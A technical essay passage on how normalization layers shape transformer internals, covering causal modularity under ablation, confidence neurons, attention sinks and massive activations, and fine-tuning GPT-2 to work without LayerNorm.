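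## Whether a shared scale makes components non-modular

An ablation can isolate one component only if the rest of the model keeps working as before. With normalization, removing one component changes the contributions of all the others. This seems to violate the condition, but whether it does depends on what has to stay the same.

### Modularity in causal models

The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes a causal system as a set of equations, each giving one variable's value in terms of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that, in his account, each equation represents a separate mechanism, which can be disrupted without disrupting the others. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations the same, although their results change if they depend on that variable. Philosophers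 call this independence between mechanisms *modularity*. Machine-learning researchers also use the word for a different property, the division of a network into parts with separate tasks.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats a language model as a causal system in Pearl's sense, with the prompt as the outside input and the activations as variables. The two graphs below take Pearl's condition, which he stated for causal systems in general, and apply it to normalization. The conclusions drawn from them are inferences from his definition, not claims he made.

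### One ablation, two causal graphs

Consider a head in the last block of a Pythia model, with the mean subtraction folded away and the constants left out. If $S$ is a variable of its own, arrows run from every component to the final stream, from the stream to $S$, and from both the stream and $S$ to the logits:

$$r=\sum_i c_i,\qquad S=\frac{|r|}{\sqrt d},\qquad \text{logit}=\frac{w\cdot r}{S}$$

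Zero ablation replaces the head's equation with $c=0$. The stream is still the sum of the components, the model still calculates $S$ from the stream's length, and the logit is still the same quotient. The values of $S$ and the logit change only because their inputs have changed, so modularity holds.

A graph can also leave out $S$ and give each component a contribution $a_i$ to the logit, which is the sum of these contributions. If $S$ is 5 in the ordinary run, the equation for each contribution is $a_i=0.2\,(w\cdot c_i)$. When the ablation lowers $S$ to 4.9, the correct factor becomes about 0.204. This graph is not modular, because intervening on one component changes the equations for all the others.

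The graph without $S$ would be modular again if every contribution had an arrow from every component. Pythia-160M has 157 components, so this would take 24,649 arrows. With $S$, 472 are enough: one from each component to the stream, one from the stream to $S$, and two into each contribution, from its own component and from $S$.

A researcher who only removed components and recorded which contributions changed would arrive at the larger graph. Biologists use a similar procedure to study gene regulation. *Mechanistic Explanation* (Woodward, 2013) describes a diagram of gene regulation in the sea urchin embryo, for which researchers disrupted genes one at a time and noted which others changed their activity. Woodward notes that an arrow in the diagram shows that one thing depends on another, but not how. Applied to contributions, the procedure would connect nearly every pair of components without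 showing that all these connections run through one number.

We can also eliminate $S$ by substituting its formula into the equation for the logit. The resulting equation is correct for every ablation, but it can't predict the effect of freezing the scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a linear example of the same problem. If $Y=aX+U$ and $Z=bX+cY+V$, substitution gives $Z=dX+W$, with $d=b+ac$ and $W=cU+V$. Both versions fit the same observations of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, but only the original predicts that an intervention on $Y$ will change $Z$.

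### A component's rule and its contribution

Both graphs give the same value for every number the model produces, but they define a component's causal role differently. The role can be the component's *rule*, which is how it calculates its output from its input, or its *contribution*, which is what that output adds to a logit after the division by $S$. Removing a last-block head in Pythia changes the contributions of all other components but not their rules or outputs.

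The same thing happens with shares of a total. If three people put $10, $20 and $30 into a fund, the second person has paid a third of it. If the first person withdraws, the second person's share rises to 40%, although her contribution hasn't changed.

Removing a head in an earlier block can also change the outputs of later components, partly because the internal normalizations recalculate their scales, but the rules those components follow stay the same. In OLMo 2, which uses output normalization, it also matters where a component ends. Removing one head changes the outputs of the others in its layer if a head's output is defined as the vector after that normalization, but not if it is defined as the vector before it.

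Researchers can also change a component's rule without removing it. Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to round the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision, and left all other weights alone. The ten heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference between the two names fell by only 0.54. Later components and the final normalization offset the rest of the loss while following their original rules.

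Woodward quotes a definition from the biologists von Dassow and Munro that makes the same distinction. They say that describing a mechanism means describing its parts, how each part behaves intrinsically and how those behaviours are coupled. On this view, a component's rule belongs to the part and $S$ belongs to the coupling. Gupta and colleagues treat normalization similarly, giving it a separate term and denying that it is "a third population of compensating components".

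The distinction also helps with Rushing and Nanda's question of whether a component with a large direct effect is irrelevant, or important but compensated for, if the model fully repairs its loss. Both can be true, because the component supplied part of the logit in the ordinary run, and the model would have reached the same logit without it. The phrase "true effect" could refer to either fact, and better measurements won't settle which.

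The modularity of the graph with $S$ is not very informative, however. A neural network is a computer program, so a researcher can overwrite any intermediate result and let the remaining code run unchanged. Even a very tangled network would pass Pearl's test if every step had its own variable. The failure of the graph without $S$ is more informative, because it shows that leaving out $S$, a common simplification, gives wrong predictions.

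### What each intervention estimates

In causal terms, $S$ is a *mediator*, a variable through which a component affects the logits. The earlier example of a head with a direct effect of 1 on a logit of 10, whose removal lowers the scale by 2%, gives four possible runs:

| | Old scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| Head present | 10.00 | 10.20 |
| Head removed | 9.00 | 9.18 |

Removing the head with the scale frozen causes a drop of 1.00, which is the head's effect with one mediator held fixed. An ordinary ablation causes a drop of 0.82 because it includes the path through $S$, which restores 0.18.

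But the size of the path through $S$ depends on whether the head is present when the scale changes. If the researcher changes the scale while the head is still present, the logit rises by 0.20 instead of 0.18, because the same ratio adds more to a larger logit. This interaction is also why the 4.5% limit in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* depends on which contribution the ratio multiplies.

The path through $S$ is part of the head's effect, because the scale changes after an ablation only because the head's output is missing from the stream. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one condition for a proper intervention is that it must not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the variable under study. A drug trial fails this condition if patients recover because someone treated them and not because of the drug. The change in scale does not violate it, since it results from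 removing the head. Rushing and Nanda's description of normalization's repair as a side effect is compatible with this, because it concerns why the repair happens and does not imply that the measured loss is wrong.

The encyclopedia also defines a causal effect as the difference between the outcomes at two settings of a variable, in stated circumstances. Zero, mean and resample ablation each compare the ordinary output with a different replacement, so they measure three different effects, and there is no reason to expect their results to agree.

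A researcher can freeze $S$ without touching the stream, because the model uses the divisor as a separate number that can be overwritten. Someone might object that the intervention is still incoherent, since $S$ is the length of the stream apart from a constant, and nobody can shorten a vector while keeping its length the same. Some accounts of causation allow only interventions that are possible in some sense, and the encyclopedia suggests that a coherent mathematical description is enough. Freezing meets that standard, even though the unmodified model would never combine that stream with that divisor.

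### Other nonlinear layers

A more serious objection is that "coupling through normalization" is only a new name for an ordinary nonlinearity, since any nonlinear combination of causes behaves this way. If $Y=X_1X_2$, the effect of changing $X_1$ depends on $X_2$. The encyclopedia says that the effect of a cause in a nonlinear system depends on the values of the other causes, so a statement of the effect must specify the circumstances.

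The objection is right about modularity, since Pearl's condition applies to normalization just as it does to other nonlinear steps. However, a researcher needs to know little to undo the effect of the final normalization, because every component at a position interacts with the others there through one measurable number, the shared scale. Predicting how removing a component changes an MLP layer's output takes much more information. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, and each neuron responds nonlinearly to its own weighted sum of the stream, so the researcher has to follow all those sums.

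*Every Ablation Is a Dose* gives an example of the correction. The researchers set two core neurons in Gemma 2 to their values on the twin statement. A later neuron then contributed 0.61 logits to the verdict on false statements. The scale ratio was 1.08, so the later neuron would have contributed about 0.57 logits at the old scale.

This advantage isn't exclusive to normalization layers, since the softmax in an attention head also divides by a shared sum. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a researcher blocks the first token, the other two weights are divided by their sum, 0.5, and become 0.6 and 0.4. The advantage doesn't extend to the internal normalizations, because a single ratio can't correct their effects on the logits.

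### How stable are the contributions?

Philosophers of causation also have a measure that allows for degrees. *Causation in biology* (2010) calls a causal relationship *stable* to the extent that it continues to hold when background conditions change. Woodward's example is Huntington's disease, which develops in people who have more than forty repeats of a short DNA sequence in one gene. This relationship holds across a wide range of environments and variations in other genes. Many other links between genes and traits are much less stable.

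In a transformer, we can treat the other components as the background and ask how much one component's contribution changes when some of them are missing. Changing one small unit makes little difference. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports that replacing a single later neuron's activation changed the final scale by less than 1% in all three models checked. Replacing the core neurons' values with those from the twin statement gave scale ratios between 0.99 and 1.03 in five of six cases and 1.08 in the sixth. Moving the core neurons' values four times as far gave ratios from 0.89 to 1.16.

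When a single head is removed, a ratio near 1.02 leaves each remaining contribution almost the same, since a component that contributes 1 logit gains only 0.02. But all the contributions grow at once, so normalization can restore a noticeable share of the missing effect even when each one barely changes.

Large ablations are another matter. Consider again the stream of 100 components of equal length, all at right angles to each other, that contribute equally to a logit of 10. After the removal of $k$ components, the scale falls to $\sqrt{1-k/100}$ of its old value:

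| Components removed | Contribution of each survivor | Logit | Loss from removing one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 7.07 | 0.07 |
| 90 | 0.32 | 3.16 | 0.16 |
| 99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The vector that each component writes is the same in every row. Yet the last remaining component contributes ten times as much as it did originally, and removing it lowers the logit by twenty times as much as removing the first. With half the components removed, the logit is 7.07, but a researcher who still used the original contributions would predict 5.

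Trained components aren't all at right angles to each other, so real models won't follow this table closely. The scale can even rise, as it apparently did in GPT-2 XL when Gupta and colleagues removed more than about 140 heads. Knowing how many components were removed is therefore not enough to predict how the surviving contributions will change.

Stability matters most when a measurement will be used in new circumstances, because, as Woodward notes, more stable relationships carry over better to other contexts and are more useful for prediction. Gupta and colleagues simulated pruning by zeroing half the attention heads, apart from those that suppress the correct name. Contributions measured in the intact model give a reasonable first estimate of the effect of removing one head, but a researcher pruning on that scale would need to recalculate them as heads are removed.

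## How trained models use the shared scale

The scale $S$ also changes in ordinary runs, without any ablation. A component that writes a long vector on one token and a short one on the next changes how much every other component contributes at those two positions. The model could learn to use this effect during training.

*Re-examining LayerNorm* (Winsor, 2022) studied normalization in toy models, and Baroni and colleagues cite it as showing that normalization can implement complex nonlinear functions. LayerNorm is nonlinear even on vectors with two entries. Without the gain, the bias and $\epsilon$, it turns both (3, 1) and (100, 1) into (1, −1), and it turns (1, 3) into (−1, 1), so the output shows only which entry is larger.

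RMSNorm can produce a smoother function. If one entry is a signal $x$ and the other is always 1, the first entry of the output is

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,x}{\sqrt{x^2+1}}$$

The output is 0.14 for a signal of 0.1, 1 for a signal of 1, and 1.41 for a signal of 10. It is almost proportional to the signal when the signal is small and levels off as the signal grows, like some activation functions.

These examples don't show whether language models have learned anything similar. The clearest evidence that they have comes from neurons that adjust the confidence of predictions.

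### Confidence neurons

A neuron in an MLP layer computes one number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed output vector $v$ to the stream. Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2, Pythia and other models, and found some that had very long output vectors but little effect on which token the model predicted. They inferred that these neurons must be useful, because weight decay would otherwise have shrunk their output vectors. They concluded that these neurons, called *confidence neurons* or *entropy neurons*, regulate the model's confidence.

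The mechanism depends on directions in the stream that the unembedding almost ignores, which Stolfo and colleagues call an *effective null space*. A vector written there hardly changes any logit directly, but it usually makes the stream longer. The final normalization then divides everything by a larger $S$, so the differences between logits shrink and the output becomes less certain. If $r$ is the rest of the stream, and the neuron has activation $a$ and writes at a right angle to $r$, then

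$$\text{logit}'=\frac{|r|}{\sqrt{|r|^2+a^2|v|^2}}\;\text{logit}$$

Suppose the rest of the stream has length 100 and the neuron adds a vector of length 50. The scale rises by 12%, which multiplies every logit by 0.894. If the most likely token is 3 logits ahead of the only other plausible token, the gap falls to 2.68 and the most likely token's probability falls from 95.3% to 93.6%.

This can improve predictions if the model would otherwise be too confident. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. In the example, the neuron increases the loss by about 0.02 when the leading token is correct and reduces it by about 0.30 when the rival token is correct, so it lowers the average loss if the rival is correct more than about 5.5% of the time. Stolfo and colleagues observed the same trade-off in real models, where neurons that lowered confidence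 made performance worse when the model was right and better when it was wrong.

### How to identify a confidence neuron

Two properties of a neuron's weights make it a candidate. Its output vector should be long, and its direct effect should be about the same on every logit. To measure the second property, Baroni and colleagues follow Stolfo and colleagues in taking the cosine between $v$ and each token's row $w_t$ of the unembedding, and then the variance of these cosines over the vocabulary:

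$$\text{LogitVar}(v)=\text{Var}_t\left(\frac{w_t\cdot v}{|w_t|\,|v|}\right)$$

The variance is low if $v$ is nearly orthogonal to every row or shifts all the logits by similar amounts. In either case, $v$ doesn't change the probabilities much at a fixed scale. Baroni and colleagues rank neurons by $|v|/\text{LogitVar}(v)$, which is highest for long vectors with a uniform effect.

The ranking uses only weights, so it can't establish that a neuron works through the final scale $S$. To check that, a researcher can ablate the neuron once with $S$ frozen and once with $S$ recalculated. In the two-token example, removing the neuron raises the leading token's probability from 93.6% to 95.3% if the model recalculates $S$, but leaves it at 93.6% if $S$ is frozen. Stolfo and colleagues used a metric for how strongly a neuron's effect depends on normalization. The neurons it identified changed the output's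 entropy, a measure of uncertainty, with minimal effect on the prediction.

They also note that the assumptions behind direct logit attribution would have hidden this mechanism. A confidence neuron's direct effect on the differences between logits, calculated with the normalization scale held fixed, is close to zero even if the neuron substantially changes the probabilities.

### Confidence neurons in a model without normalization

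In a normalization-free model, no neuron can affect the output through $S$. Baroni and colleagues compared the original GPT-2 Medium with two fine-tuned copies, one that kept its normalization layers and one fine-tuned to work without them. Neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 ranked highest in all three models.

The researchers mean-ablated each neuron on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. In the original model, each ablation increased the loss, and ablating neuron 3144 increased it most. In the normalization-free model, none had any effect. Ablating all three neurons together in the original model lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%, as we would expect from neurons that adjust confidence without changing the ranking of tokens. In the normalization-free model, neither the entropy nor the loss changed.

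The proposed mechanism predicts this zero, since a vector in the null space has no other way to reach the logits. The result also shows that fine-tuning did not give these neurons a new role, which it could have done, for example, by turning their output vectors towards directions that the unembedding uses.

The three neurons kept their long output vectors even where they had no function. This doesn't contradict the inference from weight decay, because fine-tuning lasted only 500 steps. With the published settings, and assuming the usual form of weight decay, the decay could have shrunk a weight by at most about 0.3% in that time. The original training lasted far longer, so a vector that was still long at the end of it is better evidence of a useful role.

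Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened the neurons. Ablating these neurons changed the loss and the entropy less in the fine-tuned copy that kept its normalization layers than in the original. Part of the difference between the original and the normalization-free model may therefore come from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone did not disable the neurons, however, since they still had a noticeable effect in the fine-tuned copy. Baroni and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning settings caused the weakening, and they found that the effective null space had become slightly smaller, but they say in their post about the work that they have no good explanation.

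The same post reports that confidence neurons matter much less in the largest GPT-2 models. Larger models seem to have a less clearly defined null space, with a more gradual transition between directions the unembedding uses and those it doesn't. The direction of the effect in GPT-2 XL is unclear. The paper reports that ablating the top three neurons there made the model more confident rather than less, as if this were unusual, but the lower entropy in GPT-2 Medium also means higher confidence.

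### Overconfidence without normalization

The normalization-free GPT-2 Medium made more confident predictions than the original. Its average entropy was 2.53, equivalent to an even choice between about 13 tokens, while the original's was 2.86, equivalent to about 17.

The model's extra certainty without normalization was not justified. Baroni and colleagues measured the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model gives its top tokens a probability of 80% and is right 75% of the time, the gap is 0.05. The error was 0.034 without normalization. For the original model, they report 0.0019, which is probably a misprint for 0.019 because the confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020. If so, removing normalization made the error about 1.8 times as large, rather than the 18 times implied by the printed value.

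The loss of the confidence neurons probably explains only part of this change. Ablating the top three in the original GPT-2 Medium lowered its entropy by about 0.09 (slightly more than 3%), whereas the difference between the two models was 0.33. Lower-ranked confidence neurons and the fine-tuning itself may account for some of the rest.

Ablating the top three confidence neurons in the fine-tuned GPT-2 Small that kept normalization brought its average entropy to about 2.785, matching the normalization-free model, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. Missing confidence neurons could therefore explain the normalization-free model's average certainty, but not its worse predictions.

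The results for GPT-2 XL show why entropy is a poor measure of overconfidence by itself:

| GPT-2 XL | Entropy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned with normalization | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned without normalization | 2.381 | 0.025 |

The copy that kept normalization made the most certain predictions of the three models, but it was as well calibrated as the original. Removing normalization made calibration slightly worse, though much less than in GPT-2 Medium. The conference slides for *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

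The final normalization may also help calibration without any specialized neurons, because it limits how large the logits can become. Before the gain, the normalized vector has length $\sqrt d$, so apart from the bias, no logit can exceed $\sqrt d$ times the length of its folded unembedding row. Without normalization, a longer residual stream vector can by itself make a model more confident. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) describes another way to remove normalization from a model, but by default it keeps the final normalization as an "implicit scale anchor".

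### The first token

In many transformers, the stream becomes far longer at the first position of a text than anywhere else. Baroni and colleagues found that attention in layer 3 of GPT-2 Medium increased the stream's length there from about 500 to about 3,600, nearly ten times its length at other positions. The last few layers shrank the stream back towards its earlier length.

While the long vector is present, other components can hardly change the direction of the stream at that position. A write of length 100 at a right angle to the stream turns it by only 1.6 degrees, compared with about 11 degrees before the growth. Normalization also divides the write by a scale about seven times as large before a later layer uses it. But the write remains in the stream, so it can become important again if the last layers remove the long vector.

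Researchers have linked this growth to *attention sinks*. The weights in an attention head must add up to 1, even if no earlier token is relevant to the current one, and many heads put much of their weight on the first token. The long vector can attract attention through its direction, but not through its length alone, because the internal normalization divides by that length before the head computes its keys. Later writes hardly change the vector's direction, so every subsequent head receives nearly the same input at that position, which makes the first token easy to single out.

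The normalization-free GPT-2 Medium has no such long vector, and the length at the first position stayed between about 300 and 500 throughout the network. A constant divisor can't compensate for unusual lengths, so a stream seven times as long as usual would reach the next layer seven times as large. The fine-tuning included a penalty for unequal lengths, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in experiments without it.

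Most attention sinks remained after the long vector disappeared, so the model must have another way to direct attention to the first token. The share of heads in which the first token received at least 30% of the attention fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. The confidence intervals (53.1% to 58.1% and 42.0% to 48.5%) don't overlap, so the decrease is probably real. Part of it may come from fine-tuning, since the comparison is with the original model and not with the fine-tuned copy that kept normalization.

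Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, examined how such long vectors arise in newer models. A few entries in these vectors, called *massive activations*, are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Shi and colleagues found that massive activations emerge in a single layer, layer 7 in Qwen3-4B, and then persist through the residual stream. In that model, the first token's vector comes out of RMSNorm at about the same length as the others until layer 7, where it comes out much longer.

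RMSNorm divides every vector by its own size, but it can still amplify some vectors more than others because the learned gain acts after the division. For example, the vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have a root mean square of 1. With a gain of (3, 1, 1, 1), the first becomes a vector of length 6 and the second a vector of length about 3.5. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector is concentrated in the entries with large gains, so RMSNorm amplifies it more than the other tokens' vectors. The MLP layer then amplifies it much further. Shi and colleagues identify the MLP layer as the main cause of the amplification and describe RMSNorm as regulating the size.

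The gain is a learned constant that can be folded into the MLP layer's weights, so this step does not depend on division by $S$. The division matters afterwards, when the massive entries determine almost the entire scale at that position. Shi and colleagues found that the vector's length then stayed stable through the middle layers, and that its direction hardly varied between layers or between inputs. Qwen3-4B has no special start token, so the texts began with different words, but the direction was still stable.

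Attention sinks appeared in the layer immediately after the massive activations. Shi and colleagues weakened both by masking the entries with large gains at the attention layers' inputs. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, the masking raised scores on five benchmarks by 0.09 to 0.85 percentage points without further training. They conclude that sinks serve a purpose and are better reduced than eliminated. The improvements are small, but they suggest that the fixed direction has a drawback as well as a use.

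### Layers without access to the stream's length

As Figliolia and Millidge noted, a pre-norm layer can't adjust its output to the length of the stream, because the normalization at its input removes that information.

Dividing by the scale also has the advantage of making the next layer less sensitive as the stream vector gets longer, because a change of a given size in the stream reaches that layer divided by $S$. *LayerNorm as Implicit Gain Control in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) describes this effect in models that apply the same block repeatedly. Normalization inside the block makes it less sensitive as the activations grow, like an automatic volume control.

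In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) considered whether the missing information about length could explain why each layer unexpectedly cancels part of what the previous one wrote.

One study summed the attention and MLP outputs of each block and measured the cosine between these sums at different layers, using about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart mostly had cosines near zero or positive. For two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, a cosine below −0.1 would be a six-sigma event. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of each network and was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

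Patrawala and colleagues also showed that the later layer responds to the earlier one. They scaled the earlier layer's output within the later layer's input by factors between 0 and 2. As the factor increased, the later layer opposed the earlier one more strongly, and the increase was nearly linear. When they removed the earlier output, some later layers wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, which would contribute to self-repair after an ablation.

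They call the missing information about the stream's length *layernorm blindness*. They hypothesize that a layer writes more than necessary so that its output still has an effect when the stream is long, and that the next layer removes the excess. They give two reasons why this can't be the full explanation.

The later layer removes some of what the earlier layer wrote and strengthens other parts. If the earlier output were simply too long, the later layer should shrink all of it by the same proportion. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how the later layer responds to small changes in the fifty directions in which the earlier output was strongest, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance. The responses clustered around −1, which cancels a change completely, and +0.5, which increases it by half.

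They propose that a layer writes several candidate interpretations of a token and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. For the final "202" in "1,808,202", the candidates might include "hundred", "thousand" and "million". This would explain why they found more cancellation later in a text, where more context is available, but they did not test the proposal directly.

Their other reason is that the pattern also occurs in models with different normalization:

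| Models | Normalized input | Normalized output | Adjacent layers oppose each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original OLMo | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-2, Phi-3 | Yes | No | No |
| Gemma 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, more strongly than in Gemma 1 |
| OLMo 2 | No | Yes | Yes |

The OLMo 2 result is weaker evidence than it looks because normalization sets the size of each attention or MLP output. The layers receive the stream's length but can't write a longer vector when the stream is longer. Gemma 2 has the same restriction, and its layers don't receive the length at all. No model in the table lets a layer both receive the stream's length and adjust the size of its output accordingly.

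GPT-2 and Phi-3 provide stronger evidence that missing information about length is not enough to produce the pattern. Their layers receive no more information about length than those of Llama 3, yet they don't oppose each other in this way. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may have prevented it, since both designs include dropout after the attention and MLP layers. The amount of training also matters, because the pattern was absent in OLMo 7B after 5% of its training and had begun to appear after 21%.

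The responses near −1 show that layers in Llama 3.1 8B can erase parts of recent writes almost completely, although Heimersheim and Turner suggested that models let old information fade as the stream grows because erasing it is difficult. Such erasure is possible if $S$ varies little between inputs at a given depth, since the layer's weights can then include the right multiplier. Heimersheim and Turner found their evidence for fading in GPT-2 XL, which belongs to a family in which Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic cancellation between adjacent layers. Model families may therefore differ in how they remove old information.

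The beginning-of-text token is an exception even in models with strong cancellation. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted the pairs of adjacent layers with a cosine below −0.1. Most tokens averaged about 8 to 12 such pairs, but the beginning-of-text token had none. They attribute this to the token's lack of earlier context. The length of the stream at the first position could also contribute, because a write of ordinary size would hardly change the normalized input to the next layer. A researcher could separate the two explanations by shortening the first token's vector and checking whether the cancellation appears.

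## Removing normalization from GPT-2 by fine-tuning

A trained model can use its normalization scales without depending on them. To find out how much GPT-2 depends on them, Heimersheim and later Baroni and colleagues replaced each scale with a constant, layer by layer, while continuing to train the model. The resulting models no longer compute any scale from the input, and on most text they predict the next token almost as well as the originals.

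### Replacing the scale with a constant

A constant-scale layer keeps every part of LayerNorm except the calculation of $S$:

$$\frac{x-\mu}{\bar S}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Here $\bar S$ is the average of the scales that the layer computed on ordinary text. Because the layer now divides by a constant, researchers can fold the entire layer into the next layer's weights after training.

Replacing the scale $S$ with the constant $\bar S$ multiplies the next layer's usual input by $S/\bar S$, so if the true scale is 10% above the constant, the input vector is 10% too long. At most positions the change is small, because GPT-2's scales at a given layer vary little from text to text. The exceptions are the first position and the end-of-text tokens that separate documents, where $S$ tends to be much larger.

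When Heimersheim froze every normalization layer of GPT-2 Small at once, the loss became undefined or stayed far above 20. The frozen model was much worse than one that gave equal probability to all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, which would have a loss of about 10.8.

The algebra suggests why. If only one layer has a constant scale, the next normalization layer still corrects the length of its own input, but no layer does this if they all have constant scales. An input that is too long then makes a layer's output longer, which lengthens the residual stream and the next layer's input. If the error grew by 5% at each of GPT-2 Small's 24 internal normalizations, it would grow by a factor of 3.2 by the end. At the first position, the error is large from the start.

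One of Heimersheim's runs fits this explanation. Its published schedule disables all the internal normalizations at step 50, but keeps the final one and a separate constant for the first position until later. The model recovered, but its loss never fell below 3.1, worse than in the more gradual runs.

### The first demonstration

Heimersheim fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. Each step used 491,520 tokens. Most runs took about 1,000 steps, or 500 million tokens, and about two hours on a single A100 GPU.

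The normalization before each attention layer feeds the queries and keys and also the values, which are the vectors that a head copies from the positions it attends to. Heimersheim treated the input to the values separately, because freezing its scale disturbed the model more. The order of removal was therefore:

1. the inputs to the MLP layers
2. the inputs to the queries and keys
3. the inputs to the values
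4. the final normalization

The values are probably more sensitive because nothing limits their size. Attention weights add up to 1 however large the queries and keys are, but doubling the length of a value vector doubles its contribution to the head's output. Since many heads attend strongly to the first token, an oversized value vector at that position would affect much of the model.

To avoid this, Heimersheim calculated two constants for each layer from 16 prompts, one from the first tokens and one from all the others. The first-token constant applied to the first position at every layer and, for the value inputs, also to end-of-text tokens. Near the end of training, Heimersheim removed these exceptions, so that each layer divided by the same number at every position.

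Fine-tuning on OpenWebText improves the loss on OpenWebText even if the normalization layers stay in place. Heimersheim therefore fine-tuned control models with all their normalization layers:

| GPT-2 Small | Loss on OpenWebText | Loss on The Pile | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.095 | 2.856 | 29.56% |
| Control, 1,000 steps | 2.989 | 2.880 | 29.82% |
| Without normalization, 1,000 steps | 3.014 | 2.926 | 29.54% |
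| Control, 1,200 steps | 2.966 | 2.850 | 30.01% |
| Without normalization, 1,200 steps | 3.000 | 2.900 | 29.51% |

The 1,200-step runs, which lowered the learning rate over time, gave the best results. In both comparisons, removing normalization raised the loss by about 0.03 on OpenWebText and 0.05 on The Pile. HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most plausible of four endings to a passage, is less informative because GPT-2 Small scores only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, with or without normalization.

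Heimersheim estimated that increasing the loss by 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model by about a fifth, from 117 million parameters to 93 million, with the same computing budget. That difference would matter to a company selling access to a model, and Heimersheim did not expect anyone to remove normalization from a commercial one. The aim was a model of similar ability that researchers could analyze more easily.

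The exact schedule made little difference once the removal was gradual enough. The four more gradual runs ended with losses between 3.000 and 3.014 on OpenWebText, even though one disabled normalization at all the MLP inputs at once and another made each removal in a separate step. The run with separate steps avoided large jumps in the loss but did not produce the best model. In the runs with a falling learning rate, the loss began to rise again long after the last normalization layer was removed, and Heimersheim could not explain why.

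### The protocol for larger models

Baroni and colleagues, a group that included Heimersheim, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Their procedure was:

1. Fine-tune the model with all its normalization layers for 20 to 50 steps.
2. For each batch, calculate $S$ at every position and average the results separately for each normalization layer. In GPT-2 Large and XL, use an exponential moving average, which combines each new average with those of earlier batches so that one unusual batch has less influence.
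3. Replace the normalization before the first block's MLP layer with a constant-scale layer, using the current average as $\bar S$. Keep that number fixed from then on.
4. Train for a few steps, then do the same in the next block, until no MLP layer has a normalized input.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the inputs to the queries and keys, and then for the inputs to the values, with longer gaps between the value inputs.
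6. Replace the final normalization and continue training.

Calculating the average just before each replacement matters because the scales drift during fine-tuning. A constant measured at the start could be wrong by the time it was used, especially in GPT-2 XL, where the last replacement came at step 722.

| | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP inputs replaced (steps) | 20–42 | 20–66 | 30–170 | 50–238 |
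| Query and key inputs replaced (steps) | 44–66 | 68–114 | 174–314 | 242–430 |
| Value inputs replaced (steps) | 68–101 | 116–185 | 318–528 | 434–716 |
| Final normalization replaced (step) | 104 | 188 | 534 | 722 |
| Gap between MLP, query and key replacements | 2 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 4 steps |
| Gap between value replacements | 3 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps | 6 steps |
| Last training step | 300 | 500 | 600 | 800 |
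| Training tokens (millions) | 157 | 259 | 310 | 413 |
| GPU hours | 1.5 | 3.5 | 8 | 26 |

The token counts, calculated from the published batch sizes, show that XL used about 2.6 times as much data as Small, although it has twelve times as many parameters. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows more slowly than the model, which makes removal from larger models look feasible. But these are the lengths of four successful runs, not the shortest that would have worked. The GPU hours also exclude the search for suitable settings, and Baroni and colleagues report that Large and XL required a lot of compute-heavy tuning, even though the basic strategy carried over from the smaller models.

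The gaps between removals may be longer than necessary for some layers. In some experiments, Baroni and colleagues could remove normalization from all the MLP inputs at once, or from all the query and key inputs at once. Only the value inputs always needed gaps.

### Evening out the scales

An early version of the protocol worked on GPT-2 Small but failed on larger models. Baroni and colleagues then added an *auxiliary loss*, a second quantity that training minimizes along with the prediction error:

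$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\cdot\text{average over positions of }(S-\hat S)^2$$

The target $\hat S$ is the average scale in the current batch. The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, was 0.1 for Small and Medium, 0.03 for Large and 0.01 for XL. Minimizing the penalty trains the model to give its residual stream similar lengths at all positions, so that one constant can replace the different scales.

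The target excludes the first position and end-of-text tokens, but the penalty still applies to them. Suppose the first position has a scale of 30 and three others have scales of 9, 10 and 11. The average of all four is 15, and using it as the target would push the other three towards longer vectors. Excluding the first position gives a target of 10. The other three are already close to that, so almost the entire penalty falls on the first position.

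Baroni and colleagues apply the penalty only at the final normalization. Every component's output passes through that point, so a penalty there can control lengths throughout the model. The penalty fell quickly at the start of fine-tuning, and the prediction loss was less erratic than in runs without the penalty. The largest remaining jumps in the loss occurred while normalization was being removed from the MLP inputs, which was the first stage of removal.

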